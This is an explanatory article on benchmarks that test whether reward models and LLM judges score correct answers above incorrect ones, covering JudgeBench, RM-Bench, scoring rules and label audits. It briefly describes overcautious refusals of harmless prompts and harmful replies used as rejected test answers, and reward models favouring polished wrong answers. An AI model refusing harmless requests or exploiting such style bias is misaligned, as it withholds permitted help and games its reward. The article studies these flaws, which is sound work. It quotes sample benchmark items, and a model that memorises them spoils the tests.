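# Testing Whether Reward Models Can Judge Factual and Logical Correctness

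## What reward models score, and what counts as correct

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to train a model or to choose among several of its answers. Most reward models are themselves language models, and most learn from records of which of two answers a rater preferred. These records are evidence of truth only to the extent that raters noticed what was true. Since 2024, researchers have therefore built test sets that check specifically whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one.

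### What the scores are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. Labellers then rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the team trains a reward model to predict which answer the labellers would prefer. Finally the language model, now called the policy model, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal of this last step as

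average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy model and π_ref is the same model before this step. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and λ sets the price of drifting.

In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy model, scores each one and keeps the answer with the highest score, without changing the policy model. If fifteen of sixteen answers are right but the wrong one gets the top score, the user receives the wrong one. Developers also use this kind of ranking to choose training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection sampling alongside best-of-N. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers to existing prompts, the reward model ranks them, and the highest-ranked answers become training data. If the reward model ranks a wrong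 answer too highly, a model may then be trained on it.

Not all training needs a learned reward. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models* that programs can check answers in mathematics and code, while general tasks still depend on reward models. When testing reward models, researchers can therefore label answers most reliably in the fields where a learned reward model is least necessary. Whether a good result in those fields carries over to others is an open question in each case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models get worse when the subject or difficulty of the questions shifts.

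### From preferences to a number

The standard method for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. For two answers to a prompt x, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

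The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the answers score 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only the difference counts. Scores of 3 and 2 therefore carry the same information as −7 and −8. No score serves as a cutoff below which an answer counts as wrong, and two wrong answers can make a usable training pair.

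To train the reward model, developers take pairs in which one answer carries the label "chosen" and the other "rejected", and minimize the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

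This formula has no term for truth, and its only information about the quality of the two answers is which one was labelled "chosen". A developer could fill the pairs with correct and incorrect solutions, and the same loss would then produce something closer to an error detector. What the score measures therefore depends on how the labellers chose, and they have often chosen on grounds other than accuracy. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters that "helpful" meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation.

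Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much accuracy affects people's ratings of a text. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and a separate group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The researchers then instructed models to write in an assertive or a timid tone and checked a subset of the results themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. The size of the effect may well differ in other settings, because the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 2023 models, and the researchers served as their own experts. The study still shows that a preference label doesn't reliably indicate whether a text is correct.

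The preferences also don't always come from people. Malik and colleagues describe a widely used training set of about 270,000 comparisons made by the language model GPT-4o, which therefore contains GPT-4o's oversights instead of those of crowdworkers.

### The kinds of judge under test

To make a scalar reward model, developers replace a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The reward model writes no reasoning, so it must do any checking in a single pass over the text.

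An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The score comes from comparing the model before and after:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β is a constant, and the last term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. An answer scores high if training made it more probable. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general test set for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They found that such scores transfer poorly to older collections of human preferences. A DPO model with 70 billion parameters got 52.8% on those collections, close to guessing, while scalar models a tenth of its size got about 75%.

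An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in words. When developers use its verdicts as rewards, they call it a generative reward model. Some generative reward models skip the written critique or follow it with a number. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, includes models that take the reward from the probability of a particular next word, such as "Yes" after a question about whether the solution is correct. A judge that writes can work through the problem before it decides, but it is less clear whether this makes it better. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, whereas Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail on reward-model tests. Both can be true because the ranking can depend on the task. In the results that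 Malik and colleagues published in 2025, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the best overall average, but on mathematics Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, beat it by 89.8% to 77.6%.

Process reward models score a solution step by step. In the usual form, defined in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the model reads the problem and the solution up to step t and returns a number between 0 and 1. What the number means depends on the training labels. Some developers label a step by whether it is correct. Others let a model finish the solution many times from that point and record how often it reaches the right answer. The two labels can differ because a correct step may lead to a dead end. A model trained on the success rate predicts outcomes and detects errors only indirectly. Outcome reward models, by contrast, learn from whether the final answer is right, so a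 flawed argument that reaches the right answer counts as a success.

### Instruction, correctness and style

An answer can ignore instructions, be incorrect or be badly written without having the other two faults. One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected answers correctly trace the word to the Greek *politikos* but lose because emojis are missing. Another prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and a rejected answer fluently explains a "bat-smacking bonus" that does not exist.

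*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for LLM judges, proposes that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and compare style last. In the paper's example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but at least attempts the question. "Madrid" should beat any answer that argues for Barcelona, however elegantly.

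Correctness strictly outranks style, so style matters only when two answers are equally correct. This is sensible when an answer names the wrong capital, but harder to defend when the correct answer is useless, such as "The capital of Spain is the city that Spain has designated as its capital." That answer arguably fails the instruction, since the person plainly wanted a name. But the top criterion then includes usefulness and completeness, and deciding whether an answer follows the instruction takes nearly as much judgment as deciding whether it reads well.

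Strictly ranking correctness first is harder to defend when the error is trivial. Given a thorough two-page history of the Spanish Civil War with one date off by a day, and a correct but thin paragraph on the same subject, the strict order favors the paragraph, but many readers would prefer the history. OpenAI gave the people who evaluated InstructGPT a softer rule: truthfulness usually comes before helpfulness, but if one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and the stakes are low, rate the helpful one higher. This rule seems better for long everyday answers, but two careful raters can apply it and disagree, which a test of correctness tries to prevent. Tan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming tasks, where one answer passes a check and the other fails it.

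### Where correctness labels come from

A correctness label marks an answer as right or wrong based on something other than taste. Every method of producing these labels has a typical fault.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | Typical fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | The final answer matches a known one | Rejects right answers in an unexpected format; accepts right answers with bad reasoning |
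| Unit tests | The code gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Accepts code whose bug no test triggers |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof follows by the rules | Needs a formal proof, and cannot tell whether the formal statement says what the author meant |
| Expert reading | A specialist found no error, or found one | Slow and expensive; experts overlook things |
| Agreement between models | Several models reach the same verdict | Accepts errors the models share; drops the cases they dispute |
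| Error injection | Someone asked for a mistake or put one in | The mistakes may differ from those models make unprompted |

Faulty answer keys can spoil a test. Tan and colleagues found that an automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong over small matters of format. When such an answer is paired with one marked correct, neither is wrong, and a judge can pick the "right" one by noticing the odd format. The team had GPT-4o-mini check each solution regardless of format and discarded every case where it disagreed with the automatic checker. Malik and colleagues read every one of their mathematics items themselves because they did not trust automatic answer extraction.

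For factual questions with no answer key, the same group collected natural answers along with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models graded each answer independently, and the team kept only the labels on which both agreed, with spot checks by hand. Relying on agreement between models deserves some suspicion, because if the judge under test has the same blind spots as the two graders, its mistakes will count as successes.

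A correctly labeled pair can also be a poor test of correctness. In the mathematics part of the first RewardBench, people wrote the chosen reference solutions and a model wrote the faulty, rejected ones. Even if every label is right, a reward model could score well by distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

### Pairwise accuracy

Nearly all these tests report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. For n pairs,

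accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) > r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues stress that this measure depends only on the ranking. A lead of 0.01 and a lead of 5 count the same, although they have very different effects in training. They also warn that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may mislead if the policy model writes answers unlike the ones in the set.

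Tests vary the basic measure, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Most RewardBench 2 items compare one chosen answer with three rejected ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%. A reward model that scores the chosen answer higher in 80% of single comparisons would pass only about 51% of such items if the three comparisons were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). JudgeBench shows a judge each pair in both orders, RM-Bench reports accuracy separately by the style of the two answers, and Preference Proxy Evaluations adds curves for the best of K answers.

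Lambert and colleagues put the highest reachable accuracy on older preference collections at 60 to 70%, because the raters disagree among themselves. Wang and colleagues put agreement between raters at about 63% on one of these collections, from the AI company Anthropic. On correctness labels, only labelling mistakes limit the reachable accuracy. A score of 70% may therefore be about as good as anyone can get on a preference set, but on a set of right and wrong answers it means that the wrong answer scored at least as high as the right one in three pairs out of ten.

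## JudgeBench: right and wrong answers from the same model

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench so that a judge can't score well by recognising who wrote each answer, as it could in the mathematics part of the first RewardBench. Each of the 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to the same hard question, both written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. The wrong answers are mistakes that GPT-4o made without being asked to.

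### From exam questions to answer pairs

The team started with questions that had known answers and an automatic way to check solutions. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics came from LiveBench, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from coding contests.

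GPT-4o then answered each question several times. On MMLU-Pro, it answered 1,400 questions five times each. The team kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This left 347 MMLU-Pro questions, from which the team randomly drew 11 pairs per discipline, for a total of 154 pairs.

The second check, by GPT-4o-mini, removed correct answers that had failed the automatic check because of their format. For example, the prompt told GPT-4o to repeat its final letter five times, but on a question about jaw muscles it wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro answers. The team later built a second set the same way from answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

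| Subject | Source of questions | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

One pair concerns the capacity of a noisy channel, meaning how many bits it can carry per use. The question limits the channel's output power to 2 units, including 1 unit of noise. One answer subtracts the noise to get a signal power of 1 and correctly arrives at 0.5 bits. The other treats all 2 units as signal and arrives at 0.79 bits. Both answers use the same formula and read like a textbook. To find the error, a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the output.

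Tan and colleagues paired right and wrong answers from the same model. If the answers came from different models, a verdict could reflect which model wrote the answer, because models have recognisable styles and judges tend to favour answers from their own model. A weaker model's mistakes may also be too easy to spot. The team expected that a model that can't answer a question consistently would have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

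Another merit of the filter is that it keeps only questions where the reward model's choice affects correctness in best-of-N selection, at least for GPT-4o. If the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, choosing between them would make no difference to correctness.

Having the same model write both answers also prevents a judge from using length to identify the right one. Right answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrong ones 561. The two answers in a pair often differ in length. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, counted only 169 pairs whose answers are within about 15% of each other in length. But in the other pairs, the right answer is longer half the time, so a judge gains nothing by preferring long answers.

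### Scoring in both orders

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, so JudgeBench shows the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs. It picks the right answer in both orders on 50 of them, contradicts itself on 30 and picks the wrong answer in both orders on 20. Its score under this rule is 50%. But of its 200 single verdicts, 50 + 50 + 30 = 130 were right, which is 65%. For a judge that never declares a tie,

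accuracy averaged over orders = two-order score + ½ · (share of contradictory pairs)

The better figure depends on how a developer uses the judge. A developer who shows it each pair once, in a random order, will get 65% accuracy. Showing it each pair in both orders and discarding the contradictions leaves 70 verdicts, of which 50 (71%) are right.

Two-order scoring also lowers the chance level. A judge that flips a fair coin for every verdict must be right in both orders, so it scores ½ · ½ = 25%. If it picks at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie, it scores one third. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues draw their "random guess" line at 50%, and they describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a bare prompt, as no better than guessing. That is too harsh, because a guessing judge would reach 50% only if it guessed once per pair and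 kept choosing the same answer after the swap.

The lowest scores in the paper mostly reflect position bias and ties. Mistral-7B, a small open model, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. PandaLM, an early model trained specifically to judge answers, returned 479 ties and scored 13.1%.

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. Its chance level therefore stays at 50%, and its score is not strictly comparable with a judge's. Skywork AI made both a scalar reward model and a judge from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The scalar model scored 62.3% and the judge 53.4%. Tan and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this one that reward models generally outperform LLM judges. But the Skywork judge picked different answers in the two orders on 18.9% of pairs and never declared a tie. Its accuracy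 averaged over the two orders was 62.9%, which eliminates the nine-point gap. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing its own judge with scalar models on RM-Bench.

### The first results and the effect of thinking longer

The original results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which now have much stronger successors. Every LLM judge in the comparison between models received a prompt to write its own answer before comparing the two candidate answers. This prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 50.9% to 56.6%.

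| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
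| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The best scalar reward model, from Skywork, scored 64.3% overall. On coding, it and three of the other four scalar models scored exactly 50%, which is chance level for a scalar model. Apparently they could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones.

OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model: it works through a problem at length before it answers, and the user can set how much effort it spends. Going from low to high effort added 36 correct pairs out of 350. Twenty of these were logic puzzles, seven were coding problems, seven were knowledge questions and two were mathematics. The pattern makes sense if thinking helps most where a judge can work the answer out. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an exam question in law may depend on a fact the model never learned. (Wrong labels, discussed below,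 may also have held the knowledge scores down.)

In the review *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, reward-model researcher Zhilin Wang (2025) suggests that reasoning models do well because they often solve the question correctly themselves and can then grade both answers against their own solution. Tan and colleagues also found that models judged the pairs about as accurately as they solved the questions, which fits this explanation.

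The same review says 350 pairs are too few for precise scores. For a score near 64%, sampling error alone is about five points in either direction, and on the 42 coding pairs a single verdict changes the score by 2.4 points. Tan and colleagues checked whether size mattered by expanding the knowledge set from 154 to 770 pairs. Six models kept the same ranking, although some scores moved by about four points. This supports trusting large differences between models, but not differences of two or three points.

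### Judging one's own answers

Drawing all the answers from GPT-4o limits the set to questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the set should be unusually hard for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues built the 270 Claude pairs to measure this effect.

| Judge | On GPT-4o's pairs | On Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
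| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1 | 32.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.5 points lower on pairs of answers it had written than on GPT-4o's pairs. The other judges dropped by between one and seven points, so Claude's pairs seem somewhat harder for everyone. The mix of subjects may explain part of this, since knowledge questions make up 57% of the Claude set and 44% of the GPT-4o set. Still, Claude's drop was 12 points larger than the largest drop among the other judges. Claude led GPT-4o by eight points on GPT-4o's pairs but trailed it by nine on its own.

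The filter selected questions that Claude finds hard, so Claude might judge another model's answers to them as badly as it judges its own. The experiment therefore can't show that models have particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes. Testing that would require collecting another model's answers to exactly the same questions. The explanation matters less to a developer who lets a model judge its own answers during training. In either case, the verdicts are least reliable on questions that the model sometimes gets right, where a correct reward could teach it the most.

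### Scores in 2026

Reasoning judges have since scored much higher than this. Li and colleagues ran fifteen LLM judges on the 350 pairs, asking for a verdict and a probability but no written reasons, with most of the reasoning models set to low effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4%. GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning, scored 71.7%.

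These scores come from showing each pair once, so the chance level is 50% and the scores are not directly comparable with o3-mini's 80.9%. If GPT-6 is right 93.1% of the time in each order, the formula above puts its two-order score between 86.3% (if all its errors come from contradictions) and 93.1% (if none do), which is above o3-mini's best in either case.

The highest scores for scalar reward models are still from 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs and reported 80.0%, or 83.4% for an experimental version with more data. They averaged the four subject scores, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs. The scores are 78.6% and 81.7% when every pair counts equally, as in the original JudgeBench paper. Averaging by subject also raises GPT-4o's score from 56.6% to 59.8%,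 and later papers have copied the higher number into tables where other scores are counted by pair.

New scalar designs from 2026 score much lower. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer and reached 66.0% after training on about 40,000 preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' two diffusion reward models scored 58.6% and 57.1%. Most of the earlier reward models in their comparison scored between 53% and 66%, and the best, a lower-scoring model from the Skywork family, reached 73.4%. The amount and quality of the training data seem to matter more here than the design of the scoring layer, though nobody has tested the new designs with Skywork's training data.

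Small generative reward models appear to do worse still, though stricter scoring may explain the difference. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave credit only when a model picked the right answer in both presentation orders. The generative reward models they compared scored between 39.1% and 51.1%, and their own, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, scored 52.0%. AdaJudge reached its 66.0% with the same base model and training pairs from the same public collection. The scoring rule would account for the entire 14-point gap if the generative model's verdict changed with the order on 28% of pairs. That rate is plausible, since *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that most models trained specifically as judges show position bias.

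| Judge or reward model | Score | How scored | Chance level | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | One order | 50% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | One order | 50% | Li and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental version | 81.7 | Scalar, counted by pair | 50% | Liu and colleagues |
| AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | Scalar | 50% | Miao and colleagues |
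| Generative reward model on Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | Both orders | 25% | Sun and colleagues |

JudgeBench now separates the strongest judges poorly. GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 each missed 24 pairs and GPT-5.4 missed 32, while sampling error at this level is nearly plus or minus three points. Among weaker judges, it still shows differences that don't appear on an easier test. JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only probabilities, tied with GPT-6 at 92.5% on a sample of the older RewardBench but scored 78.6% on JudgeBench, almost 15 points behind GPT-6. A scalar Skywork model scored 94.0% on RewardBench, higher than both, but only 71.1% on JudgeBench. The gap between JEV and GPT-6 was similar, at 14 points, in a later test that combined Claude's JudgeBench pairs with pairs from another test set, so it is probably not specific to GPT-4o's answers.

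### Wrong labels and possible contamination

When the best judges miss only 7% of pairs, it matters how many of the labels are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for bad labels with a method from educational testing. They collected the responses of 114 models to seven test sets and estimated how able each model is. For each item, the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label is

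P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When a is positive, c is the agreement rate of a very weak model and d is the agreement rate of an arbitrarily strong one. If the label is right, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better, which happens when stronger models agree with the label less.

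They flagged 21 of the 241 JudgeBench pairs they analysed, or about 9%. The rate was 14% for knowledge pairs, 7% for mathematics, 5% for reasoning and 3% for coding. Knowledge probably has the highest rate because its labels depend on MMLU-Pro's answer key, and Land and Bikel found that errors in that key carry over into later test sets.

A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Strong models may all make the same mistake, which would produce the same response pattern as a wrong label. GPT-5.4 and other strong models judged 81% of flagged items across all seven test sets to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, but they could be making that kind of mistake too. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

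A member of Li and colleagues' team, who saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts, checked every pair that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the label. The two judges disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs. The reader sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and couldn't decide on 11. The published accuracies imply that JEV matched the label on nine of the 69. The reader agreed with JEV on at most one of those nine, and so did not confirm at least eight of GPT-6's 24 recorded errors. One reader can be wrong, but the result agrees with Land and Bikel's audit, and together they suggest that differences between judges scoring above roughly 90% mean little.

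Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test's items. A good judge should usually disagree with a wrong label, so frequent agreement is suspicious. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the source of the 78.6% score, agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar reward models. They suggest that test items may have been in its training data, which Skywork gathered from public preference collections, or that developers may have tuned the data and the model toward these tests. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because Skywork has not released the training data.

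The 78% covers four preference test sets together, and JudgeBench is a small part of them, so that figure doesn't show that the model's JudgeBench score is inflated. The subject scores give some reason for caution. The model got 76.6% on knowledge, where doubtful labels are most common, while o3-mini at high effort got 67.5%. Two-order scoring and the large amount of training data may each explain some of that difference.

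Reasoning judges may also have trained on the test material. LiveBench publishes new questions every month to avoid this, but JudgeBench uses a fixed selection of them, which a model from 2026 may have seen with the answers. The method for building the pairs would still work with new questions and a current model writing the answers. Claude's pairs were harder than GPT-4o's for all five judges, so pairs written by a model from 2026 would probably be harder still.

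## RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

Schrödinger's cat is a thought experiment about quantum superposition, in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave a scalar reward model a one-sentence answer saying this, and it scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", a different phenomenon involving linked particles, made the answer wrong, but it still scored 4.47. When the wrong answer also ended with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66.

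The error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. The first comparison would still count as a success under pairwise accuracy. JudgeBench can't measure the effect of the extra clause, because its wrong answers aren't longer on average than its right ones. RM-Bench contains each right and wrong answer in three styles, so it can be used to measure how often a reward model picks the right answer when the wrong one looks better.

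### Making the right and wrong answers

For the chat part, the team took prompts about factual knowledge from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each prompt and then inserted an error, guided by 23 worked examples from the team. The error in one example was a third, "middle" cruciate ligament in the human knee. People then checked that the original answer was right and the altered one wrong, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

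The mathematics and code parts pair GPT-4o's right answers with wrong answers it gave without being asked to make mistakes, as JudgeBench does. One programming task asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and claims that it rounds this way, but Python rounds 14.5 to 14.

The safety part tests judgments about when to refuse, rather than about what is true. In 157 items the prompt only sounds alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right answer helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote after being told to be overcautious. In the other 284 items the prompt is harmful and the right answer refuses. The wrong answer is a harmful reply written by an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, so the two answers in these items come from different models.

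GPT-4o's usual answers are long and use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that version to make a concise one.

| Part | Items | Concise (tokens) | Detailed (tokens) | Detailed with Markdown (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 129 | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 | 500 | 720 |
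| Code | 228 | 503 | 628 | 664 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 | 172 | 385 |

The lengths are averages for the right answers. The item counts come from the paper's table, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a later study that uses the test, lists the same counts. But the paper's text gives 183 chat items, and its chat percentages are consistent only with that number. The 2024 chat scores probably come from a larger version of the set than the one now in use.

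### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per item:

| Right answer ↓ / wrong answer → | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is more elaborate. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. Guessing gives 50% on each. The overall score averages all nine cells and weights the four parts equally, so the 129 chat items count as much as the 529 mathematics items.

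A simplified model helps in reading the three numbers together. Suppose that the right answer leads the wrong one by d when their styles match, and that the more elaborate style earns a bonus b. The right answer then wins

- an easy comparison if d + b > 0
- a normal comparison if d > 0
- a hard comparison if d − b > 0

In the cat example, d is 0.01 and b is 0.19, so the reward model passes the normal comparison and fails the hard one. Whenever b is positive, easy accuracy will be highest and hard accuracy lowest. If the reward model scores short, plain answers higher, b is negative and the order reverses. Removing the bonus would bring easy and hard accuracy to the level of normal accuracy. Normal accuracy therefore measures how well a reward model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects its scores. In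 practice the bonus varies from answer to answer, so the three accuracies won't follow this pattern exactly.

### The 2024 results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score of the 36 models in the paper's full results.

| Part | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
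| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| All four parts | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

The abstract presents 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models, but it is the hard accuracy of this one model. (The average hard accuracy of the top twenty models happens to be close, at 46.0%, with a range from 33.1% to 69.4%.)

The 46.6% figure overstates how well the model judges factual and logical correctness, because safety comparisons raise it. Averaged over chat, mathematics and code, the model gets 86.1% on easy comparisons, 67.6% on normal ones and 31.0% on hard ones. On hard mathematics pairs, it failed to prefer the right answer about seven times out of ten. On normal code comparisons, its accuracy is 56.9%, which is not far above chance and is similar to the scores of scalar models on JudgeBench's coding pairs. When a reward model can barely tell a working program from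 a broken one, even a small bonus for style will decide most comparisons.

The bonus also varies by subject. InternLM2-20B, another scalar model, scored 92.4, 73.4 and 23.7% on easy, normal and hard chat pairs, but 64.9, 68.2 and 67.4% in mathematics, where style hardly mattered. A team that measured style bias only on chat would overestimate how much it affects this model's grading of mathematics.

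Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether a reward model avoids the problem if it scores correctness and verbosity separately, as Nvidia's Nemotron-340B does. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety part. In mathematics and code, the two sets of scores largely overlapped.

High hard accuracy alone doesn't make a good reward model. SOLAR-10.7B, a DPO model used as an implicit reward model, scored 57.5, 67.6 and 69.4% on easy, normal and hard. Its hard accuracy was almost 23 points above Skywork's, but its normal accuracy was seven points below. The rise from easy to hard suggests that SOLAR prefers brevity, which favors the correct answer in every hard comparison. The pattern is clearest on harmful prompts, where SOLAR preferred the refusal 95.7% of the time when it was the plainer answer, but only 46.7% when it was the more elaborate one. Ranking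 the 36 reward models by hard accuracy would put SOLAR second, behind another DPO model whose accuracy also rose from easy to hard.

### Does rewriting change more than style?

The three versions of an answer can differ in content as well as style, although these measures rely on the content being the same. The Markdown version of the right answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison. The plain-text version, as printed in the paper, mentions none of them, although GPT-4o's instructions were to leave the content unchanged. In mathematics, removing Markdown shortened the average right answer from 720 tokens to 500. That is a large drop if only symbols were removed, though the markup of formulas may account for some of it.

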